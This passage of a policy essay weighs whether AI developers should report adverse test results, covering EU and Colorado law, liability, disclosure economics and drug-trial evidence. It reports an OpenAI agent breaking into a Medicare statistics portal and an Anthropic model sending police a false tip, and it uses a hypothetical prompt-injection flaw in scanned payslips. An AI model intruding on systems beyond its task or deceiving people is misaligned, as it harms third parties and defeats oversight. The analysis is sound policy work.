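The bank's own rights are against the software firm. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An instruction such as "do not rely on the tool to verify income from scanned documents" would fit well if the software firm knows about the problem.

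The instructions come with the system, so they may not help with a flaw found three months later. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. This is the closest EU law comes to a recall notice for the bank. But the duty depends on a breach of the Act, and a provider could decide that the system is still robust enough despite 12 failures in 40 attempts. The article also sets no deadline in days for telling deployers.

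These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems like the lending tool, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives two new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment, education and access to essential services, including lending to individuals. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Some systems already on the market will also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until the duties apply to the lending tool, the bank has no right under these articles to hear about the scanned payslips.

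METR notes that the Code of Practice requires signatories to tell deployers and users how to report incidents. This helps the developer learn about problems at the bank, but it doesn't inform the bank of problems found in the developer's tests.

### Colorado's notice duty and its repeal

Colorado came closer than any other US state to requiring developers to report adverse results to both deployers and the government. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required the developer of a high-risk AI system to notify the Attorney General and all known deployers of any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination from the system's intended uses. The developer would have had to give notice without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days of either finding through its own testing that a deployed system had caused or was reasonably likely to have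 caused discrimination, or receiving a credible report from a deployer that the system had caused it.

The hidden-text flaw would not have qualified, because it does not involve discrimination. Suppose instead that tests showed the lending tool rating applicants lower when their payslips were in Spanish. The software firm would have had to tell the Attorney General and the bank if the tool was already in use and had probably harmed applicants. If the firm had found the problem before release, the notice duty would not have applied, but the firm would have had to describe the risk in the documentation it gave the bank. The act did not require developers to disclose trade secrets or anything that would create a security risk for them.

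The duty never took effect. The legislature had postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement, according to LawFuel. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Ogletree Deakins lists the notice to the Attorney General among the parts the legislature dropped, along with the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessment requirement.

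The replacement, SB 26-189, still requires developers to inform deployers. From 1 January 2027, developers must describe the "known limitations" of technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as lending, employment and healthcare, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). These limitations need not involve discrimination, so the new duty is broader in that respect and could cover the hidden-text flaw. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start.

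It is less clear whether the new law covers a flaw found after the sale. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* describes the bill as requiring developers to notify deployers "within a reasonable time" of material updates and of changes to the technology's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. A developer might argue that nothing has changed, because the safeguard was always weak on scans. The bank could reply that the known limitations have changed, which seems more sensible because the documentation is meant to help it use the tool safely. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, release notes on a public website can satisfy the duty only if the developer also notifies each deployer directly. Direct notice keeps deployers from missing a change because they didn't check the website.

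The frontier developer may fall outside the law. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* mentions an exclusion for companies that don't know someone else has integrated their component, and ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to be exempt if they are properly configured and governed. The developer that ran the tests might therefore have no duty to tell the software firm about them, even though the software firm would have to tell the bank what it knows.

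### The duty to warn and evidence in court

Product liability law can require a warning even if no AI statute does. American courts generally expect sellers to warn of foreseeable dangers, and many extend this duty to dangers the seller discovers after the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of case law that judges often follow, sets four conditions for requiring a warning after the sale. The seller must know, or reasonably ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm. The seller must be able to identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they are unaware of the risk. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. Finally, the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

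The developer in the example could probably meet the conditions about reaching people, at least for the software firm, because the firm has a customer account and the developer can email it. The bank's difficulty is that product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, and courts generally leave purely financial losses, such as bad loans, to contract law. A hospital that used the same model to sort scanned referral letters would have a stronger argument, since a wrongly sorted letter could delay urgent treatment. Courts have also not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

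If it does not, a claimant can still try ordinary negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) emphasizes that US courts ask what is reasonable, which may be more than an industry usually does. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Emailing known customers about a dangerous flaw is also cheap, so a developer that kept quiet might gain little by showing that its competitors keep quiet too.

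The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. A claimant would want documents such as an internal report showing that a safeguard failed in 12 of 40 attempts.

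Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not help the bank recover its losses. A patient injured because of a misread referral letter might obtain the test results, but only after the injury. The prospect of disclosure could encourage a developer to warn its customers early, but it could also lead the developer to test less or write less down.

### Contracts and system cards

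Where none of these laws applies, the bank depends on its contract with the software firm and on whatever the developer publishes. The contract can specify which findings require notice, how quickly, and to whom, but it needs to make the supplier volunteer the information. Schnurr distinguishes "push" arrangements, in which the holder sends information unprompted, from "pull" arrangements, in which the recipient has to ask for it. Push works better when the recipient may not know the information exists, as with the scanned payslips. Pull is useful when the bank has a specific question about a suspicious loan it is investigating.

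A large bank can probably negotiate such a clause, but a small clinic that signs up online usually has to accept standard terms. The clause also won't help much if the software firm has no similar agreement with the developer. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary model contract terms for high-risk systems, which could give smaller businesses a starting point.

A system card is free to read and requires no negotiation, but it describes the model around the time of release. It might report how often the model obeyed hidden instructions across all tests, without separating scanned documents from typed text. The state transparency laws would not fill this gap, because they concern catastrophic risk. The bank should test the lending tool itself, but Schnurr notes that tests of a finished system can miss vulnerabilities that a supplier knows about.

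### Whether a notice would help attackers

A developer with thousands of customers might object that a notice sent to all of them can't be kept secret. Some customers could be careless, and a criminal could open an account to receive the warnings. A fraudster would learn where to look from a notice that mentions scanned payslips, even if it left out the exact wording of the attack. Schnurr takes this concern seriously and suggests that suppliers could give some details about vulnerabilities to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of to the businesses that use their products. He acknowledges that Article 25 alone does not currently provide a legal basis for either arrangement.

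The usual reply is that a deployer can protect itself without knowing how to carry out the attack. The developer could tell businesses that process scanned documents which version of the model is affected, that it may follow instructions hidden in images, and that staff should verify incomes separately until a fix arrives. It could share the test prompts only with regulators and with customers that have a security team and a reason to reproduce the failure. Other customers, such as a company that uses the model to summarize its own meetings, would need no notice until the developer had fixed the problem. Limiting notices in this way also makes customers less likely to receive so many warnings that they ignore them.

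This works for the payslips because the precaution is simple and the attack takes some skill. It works less well if the precaution reveals how the attack works, or if the only precaution is to stop using the model. In those cases, a short delay would be reasonable if the developer could fix the flaw on its own servers within a few days. If the fix would take months, keeping quiet would leave the bank exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

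The developer also has to know what the affected uses are before it can limit a notice to them. The developer in the example knows the software firm but may never have heard of the bank. It could send the warning to the software firm and require the firm to pass it on. Schnurr thinks information should generally travel this way, but each company in the chain could delay the warning or leave something out. If the developer had published the model's weights for anyone to download, it might have no customer list, and a public notice could be the only way to reach the bank.

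Cybersecurity offers a precedent for the timing. Kierans and colleagues describe a model of liability based on continuous monitoring, coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities and a duty on developers to patch them. Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw typically give the maker time to fix it before publishing the details. A deployer still needs to hear about the flaw after the developer fixes it. The bank may have approved loans on doctored payslips in the three months before the developer found the problem, and it would need the dates and the affected version to know which loans to recheck.

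## The case for a duty to report adverse results

Supporters of a broad duty want developers to report adverse results as soon as they find them, before anyone gets hurt. The state laws set firm deadlines only for incidents, so the developer in the pathogen case could wait until release and then describe the result in one sentence. Under a broad duty, officials would get the result in time to rerun the test or ask the developer to delay the release.

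### Reporting before anyone knows what a result means

Arnold and Llerena think the state laws get the order wrong by requiring facts about deception and catastrophic risk before a report is due. The report would help establish those facts, because officials can't investigate an event they haven't heard about.

They would instead require developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. These tests are much easier to apply. A developer knows on the day of an evaluation whether the result surprised it, even if it takes months to work out what the result means.

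A broad trigger would produce more reports, and many would turn out not to matter. Arnold and Llerena accept this because the reports could be short, and they would keep the narrow definitions for duties that involve more work. If developers filed 200 reports a year and each took 40 hours to write, read and follow up, the total would be 8,000 hours, roughly a year's work for four or five people. The paperwork would be a small cost for companies with revenue above $500 million, which have more reason to worry about what regulators and courts would do with the reports.

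An agency that receives results from every developer can also notice patterns that no single developer can. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of near misses can reveal recurring weaknesses that a single accident does not. If three companies each found that their models would help with the same step in growing a pathogen, each might treat the result as a quirk of its own training, but an official with all three reports would suspect a common cause.

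In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, propose that developers report near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the results of internal and external evaluations. They say that national security experts who learn of a new biological or hacking capability could then propose further tests. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive the reports, but only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models. Developers would have to share their own reports to receive those of other developers.

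Voluntary reporting also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI volunteered an account of the Hugging Face breach and then faced a series of questions about it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A duty would reduce this disadvantage because competitors would have to report too.

The United States briefly had a federal duty of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to give the federal government the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

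### Why the market doesn't force disclosure

According to a well-known economic argument, a duty to report is unnecessary because customers will assume the worst about a company that says nothing. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version in 1981.

Suppose every developer runs the same safety test and gets a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume that each model scored 50, the average. Every developer above 50 therefore gains by publishing. Those who stay silent now average 25, so customers lower their assumption to 25. This gives everyone above 25 a reason to publish, which brings the average of the rest down to 12.5. This continues until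 only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers would disclose adverse results without any law.

The argument depends on customers knowing that every developer has a score. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some developers have not run the test and cannot prove that they haven't, a silent developer might have a bad score or no score.

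Suppose that 75 of 100 developers have run the test and the other 25 would score the same on average. In equilibrium, developers with scores above 33⅓ publish them, while the 25 with lower scores stay silent, as do the 25 that never ran the test. The low scorers average about 17 and the untested developers would average 50, so customers expect a silent developer to score 33⅓. A developer with a score of 20 would lose customers by publishing it, because customers would have assumed a higher score had it stayed silent. The third of tested developers with the worst results therefore withhold them.

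The cutoff falls only slowly as more developers run the test. If a share *p* of developers has run it, the cutoff is 100 × √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)). When 99% have run it, the cutoff is still about 9, so developers with the most alarming scores can hide among the few that have no score.

Dye's version is closer to how AI evaluation works. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what the public sees. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards and found that 68% were internal. That sample includes only evaluations that developers chose to mention. A developer could run five versions of a test and publish only the most flattering result, and customers would not know about the other four.

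Customers may also care too little for their suspicion to matter. A bank that wants a model to read payslips has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help with pathogens, because the people a pathogen would harm are mostly not the bank's customers. Unravelling might therefore fail for catastrophic risks even if everyone knew which tests each developer had run. It is more likely to work for flaws that affect the customer directly, such as the payslip tool's failure to ignore hidden instructions.

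### What drug companies published and what they left out

Medicine provides some of the best evidence on what happens when the people who run tests can choose which results to publish. A drug company that wants approval in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results, including the unfavourable ones. Doctors mostly rely on medical journals, which receive only the results someone decides to write up. Researchers can therefore compare the trials submitted to the FDA with those published in journals.

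In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's records and searched for a publication that matched each one. The FDA had judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
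|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the published trials, 94% appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's data. The published trials also gave doctors an inflated idea of how well the drugs worked. The average effect size, the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. Every drug still did better than placebo in the FDA's data.

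Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Either explanation supports a duty to report, because in both cases good results reached doctors and bad ones did not. They could make the comparison only because a regulator already had the results. Nobody has a similar set of AI evaluations, so nobody can calculate how far system cards differ from what developers know.

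The analogy with drug trials is imperfect because researchers usually write a trial's plan and choose its main outcome in advance, while an AI developer may run hundreds of evaluations and revise them as it goes. This makes it harder to say what a complete set of AI results would contain. But it also gives the developer more ways to choose a favourable result, so there is no obvious reason to expect less bias in AI results than in trial results.

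Congress responded to concerns about missing results with a 2007 law that requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register, usually within a year of completing the trial. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined any.

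Reporting may still have improved. When Turner and other colleagues studied four newer antidepressants in 2022, they found that published trials exaggerated the drugs' effect by about half as much as in the earlier study. They could not tell how much of this was due to the law, because journals and companies had changed their own policies in the same period. Legislators working on AI can reasonably conclude that a duty to report needs someone to check for missing reports and impose fines.

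### Findings without a documented response

One might expect a company to act on a result that is already public, whether or not the law requires a report. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three other researchers, tests this expectation. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

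The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse. Each was an empirical finding about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly with explicit attribution.

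Governments did little better. The researchers could document that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include dangerous findings that companies acted on, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced a new safeguard without linking it to the evaluation, would count as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues give examples of government testers finding problems that developers fixed before release, which suggest that some useful work leaves little public trace. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of what is "proportionate". They claim only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently and in ways that outsiders can verify.

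The study also covers only published findings, so it excludes results that stayed inside a company or a government institute. Developers might fix unpublished problems faster than published ones, because they trust their own staff's methods, or more slowly, because nobody outside is watching.

All 154 findings were already public, so a duty to disclose would not have revealed any of them. The study supports a duty that also covers the developer's response. Suppose the evaluators in the pathogen case had published their result and the developer had said nothing. A hospital or a legislator could not tell whether the developer had fixed the weakness, disagreed with the finding or never read it. The developer could resolve the question with a two-sentence report. The researchers compare AI with other industries, including drugs, energy and finance, and similarly conclude that formal mechanisms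 for responding to findings, correcting problems and checking the corrections could make companies more consistent.

### What developers have promised to share

A duty would be less necessary if developers promised in their frameworks to report adverse results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

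These ratings cover written commitments across all of risk management, and a company could behave better than its framework promises. Still, the wording makes the commitments hard to rely on. SaferAI's researchers found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions, and some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

Promises to tell governments vary in the same way. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Under that wording, a company that had fixed the pathogen weakness would have nothing to share. Anthropic made a firmer commitment in its 2025 policy. It said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard,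 so a dangerous capability could require notice even if Anthropic had already dealt with the risk. A legislator who wanted a broad duty could adapt that commitment, and developers would find it hard to argue that compliance was impossible.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, found moderate progress among the leading companies and limited progress among the rest on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations between 2025 and 2026. A statutory duty would matter most for the companies furthest behind, since the leaders already do part of what it would require.

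### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

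Services Australia received OpenAI's email on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI's security team is known to have documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access, during a review of past training and evaluation runs that followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then took up to another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

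OpenAI said it waited to contact Services Australia because it wanted to establish the facts first, which is almost the same reason Arnold and Llerena give for reporting early. Services Australia had the server logs and could have helped establish those facts. It also needed to close the vulnerability, which anyone else could have used in those 29 days. A one-paragraph notice in mid-August would have been enough to start this work.

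The case involved an actual intrusion, so it is only indirect evidence about test results that harm nobody. A company would probably be slower to volunteer a result with no victim, but one episode can't establish that. OpenAI also told the agency without a clear legal obligation to do so. Six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour that puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that this is why the portal was not among the six cases OpenAI published with the framework.

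A duty to disclose would have shortened the 29 days, but probably not the 55 days before them, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. Detection also took up most of the delay in an Anthropic case that Hoefer describes. One of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. To shorten such delays, a legislator would need to require better monitoring as well as faster reporting.

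The Australian government also caused some of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A good law would name an office to receive the reports and give it enough staff to read them promptly.

### How a duty could be drafted

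Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most direct US attempt at such a duty in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once they know, or reasonably believe, that "reportable activity" has occurred. Despite the bill's title, this includes several things that are not incidents in the usual sense:

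- capabilities that could materially help people carry out serious cyberattacks, or develop, acquire or use biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model, without prompting, can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious security implications
- behaviour that suggests a model is trying to deceive its evaluators, escape oversight, resist shutdown or get unauthorized access to systems
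- theft of a model's weights, and attempted thefts with a credible chance of success
- near misses that luck prevented, when the developer's own safeguards did not

The Secretary could add to this list by regulation. The first item matters most for adverse results, because a developer would have to report a dangerous capability even if nobody had used the capability and the developer had not released the model.

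The bill also treats deception during tests differently from the state laws, which exclude it whenever the evaluation was designed to elicit it. Moran's bill excludes it only if the evaluation was the sole cause, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A developer that provoked deception in a highly artificial test would have nothing to report, but it would have to tell the Secretary if it had reason to think that customers would see the same behaviour.

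The pathogen result would be a close case. The developer might say that it did not reasonably believe the model could help anyone, since no virologist had checked the answers. But the bill requires only that the capability *could* materially help people who would otherwise lack it, at a level that *could* pose serious risks. The penalty is up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation is a separate offence, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the developer to report. The report could state that nobody had checked the answers, because the bill requires only information the developer knows and allows later updates.

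The payslip flaw would not qualify, since it threatens neither national security nor public safety. Even for results that do qualify, the bill would not help deployers much. It exempts reports from public records laws and sends them only to the Secretary, other US agencies and certain congressional leaders. It does not mention foreign governments. If the bill had covered the model that broke into the Medicare portal, the Commerce Department would have received a report by about 19 August, but Services Australia might still have had to wait for OpenAI's email.

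Moran would give developers legal protection in return for early reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or obtain it through a lawsuit. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty or address a risk to national security or public safety. The developer would still be liable for the underlying conduct if someone proved it with independent evidence. The original test logs would presumably remain available to a court, because the developer did not create them solely to prepare a report.

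These protections address Hoefer's concern that a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew about it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent a recurrence. But they may go too far. If a report revealed that a developer had released a model with a known and serious flaw, the regulator would have to find the evidence again elsewhere before it could impose a fine. Some supporters of a duty might accept this in order to get prompt reports, while others would protect only the report and let regulators act on the facts in it.

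The bill would not fully solve the problem that Dye identified, because it does not require developers to run any tests. The Secretary could inspect records and issue subpoenas to check compliance, so a developer would risk being caught if it hid a test. But an official who received no report could not tell whether the model was safe or the developer had not tested it. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

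A law could also require each developer to send the government a quarterly list of the dangerous-capability tests it had run, with the model version and a line on the outcome. This would work like drug trial registration and would let officials ask about a test whose result never arrived. It would also fit Arnold and Llerena's preference for reporting less urgent matters periodically, which spares developers from rushing assessments before a release. For urgent matters, they suggest that developers could send a brief notice first and a full report later if writing the full report immediately would interfere with fixing the problem.

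Congress has moved slowly. LegiScan's record of the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act* page showed two Democratic cosponsors and no votes as of late August. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu announced a separate bill in July that would combine incident reports with a power to order companies to shut down dangerous models.

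The executive branch has gone further, though mostly without compulsion. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's new AI task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and began designing a process for it. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance with channels for reporting "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's controls. The guidance also covers near misses, and an event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Congress could base a reporting duty on these definitions instead of writing its own, but an adverse result from a capability test would still need a separate trigger, because a model can correctly explain how to make a weapon while doing exactly what its testers asked.

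## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

Opponents of a broad duty want developers to decide which adverse results to disclose, to whom and when. They agree that powerful models need testing, but they think that the people who ran a test understand it best, that fixed rules are a poor fit for a young science, and that some reports would do harm. Some would accept a minimal transparency law that requires developers to publish their safety procedures but not every result. In the pathogen case, the developer could have a virologist check the 6 successful answers, repair the safeguard, and then decide whether anyone outside the company needed to know.

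### Self-policing and minimal transparency

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports.

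None of these promises commits a developer to reporting results to a government, a deployer or the public. The developer in the pathogen case could keep all four by telling its directors about the 6 successes and fixing the weakness. The signatories did leave room for more by acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord also lets companies choose their own assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. This gap is real, although her firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements.

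The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains more fully why companies want discretion. Its members may bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Few organizations can do this work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Repeating a test often exposes mistakes in the first run or shows that a small change in wording changes the outcome. An agency that received every raw result would therefore receive some wrong ones, and the developer has the logs needed to identify them.

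Companies also use this discretion to keep outside tests short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Developers are unlikely to have chosen such short notice to get the most meaningful results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, offered the simpler explanation that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

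Another reason for restraint is that legislators may write the wrong rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. Supporters of developer discretion worry more about acting early.

Dean Ball, who advised Singer and colleagues on their report and has since joined OpenAI, turned this position into a draft statute. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would have Congress declare that tort law is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to govern AI. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would publish a safety framework describing their tests, their thresholds for dangerous capabilities,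 and their planned response when a model reached one. For three years, states could not impose new disclosure mandates on how developers build, test or release models.

Ball's draft covers adverse results more directly than the state laws do. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's framework, even if nobody gets hurt. The framework must also commit the developer to reporting such incidents externally within a set time. But the developer sets both the threshold and the deadline. The 6 successes would trigger a report if the threshold were "detailed help with a pathogen", but not if it required a virologist to confirm that the help would work.

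Developers disagree about how much the law should require. Anthropic signed the accord but has also circulated a draft federal bill that would make developers test frontier models, be transparent about their findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. It has divided Anthropic from other big technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

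### Results that could help attackers

A criminal can learn from a public report which model to try and whether repeated attempts are likely to work. Suppose the developer in the pathogen case published only the success rate, 6 in 50, and kept the wording of the requests secret. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who reworded the request 20 times would have about a 92% chance of getting detailed help at least once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could also help people exploit them. The danger is greatest when the developer has released the model's weights, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

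This is a good argument against immediate publication but a much weaker one against a confidential report to a government. The developer could tell officials now and the public after it fixes the flaw. An agency that held every developer's worst results would attract spies, so reports should leave out the successful prompts unless officials need them to repeat the test.

Google, Microsoft and xAI already trust the US government with more than test results. They agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A company that can safely give officials access to a model should be able to give them a page about how the model failed a test. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would also keep part of this process secret, sharing the details of its framework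 for vetting models before release only with companies that might choose to take part.

When a developer keeps a result secret, outsiders can't help interpret it. Arnold and Llerena say many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies. These people could ask them only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published some of the facts. Arnold and Llerena accept that reports can contain hazardous information, but still want public discussion where possible.

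### Trade secrets

Disclosing an adverse result can also give competitors valuable information. If a developer disclosed that its unreleased model could carry out a month of AI research without help, its rivals would learn that this was possible and roughly when to expect it. An account of how testers got the model to do it might reveal how the developer trains its models. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders sometimes can't repeat a test because this would require access to sensitive intellectual property.

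Ball would allow redactions on much the same terms as the state laws, and would also let developers put sensitive details in a confidential annex. His framework rules would not require them to publish trade secrets. Supporters of a broad duty could accept nearly all of this, because most safety results can be understood without trade secrets. For example, a developer could report "six of 50 attempts, version 3, tested in May" without revealing anything about the model's architecture.

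Sometimes the result itself is a trade secret, as with the unreleased model that can do a month of research. The developer could report such a result to the government in confidence. Officials might still leak it or later take jobs with a competitor, so the law would need penalties for misuse. But the developer should not be the only judge of what counts as a trade secret. If officials can read the full text, they can challenge redactions that protect the company from embarrassment rather than competition.

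### Reports as evidence in lawsuits

A developer that reports a failed safeguard creates a record that it knew about the danger. If the failure later hurts someone, the claimant's lawyer will want that record. The developer's own lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less down, or to wait until they are sure of a result before reporting it. Confidentiality helps only partly, because a court can order the developer to produce its own copy even if the government keeps the report secret.

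But companies also face lawsuits when they keep quiet. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples of litigation over undisclosed risks from drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. The test logs would exist whether or not the developer filed a report. Legislators can also stop claimants from using the report itself, as Moran's bill would.

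The objection is also in tension with a preference for tort law over regulation. To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard to do without seeing the adverse results of the developer's tests.

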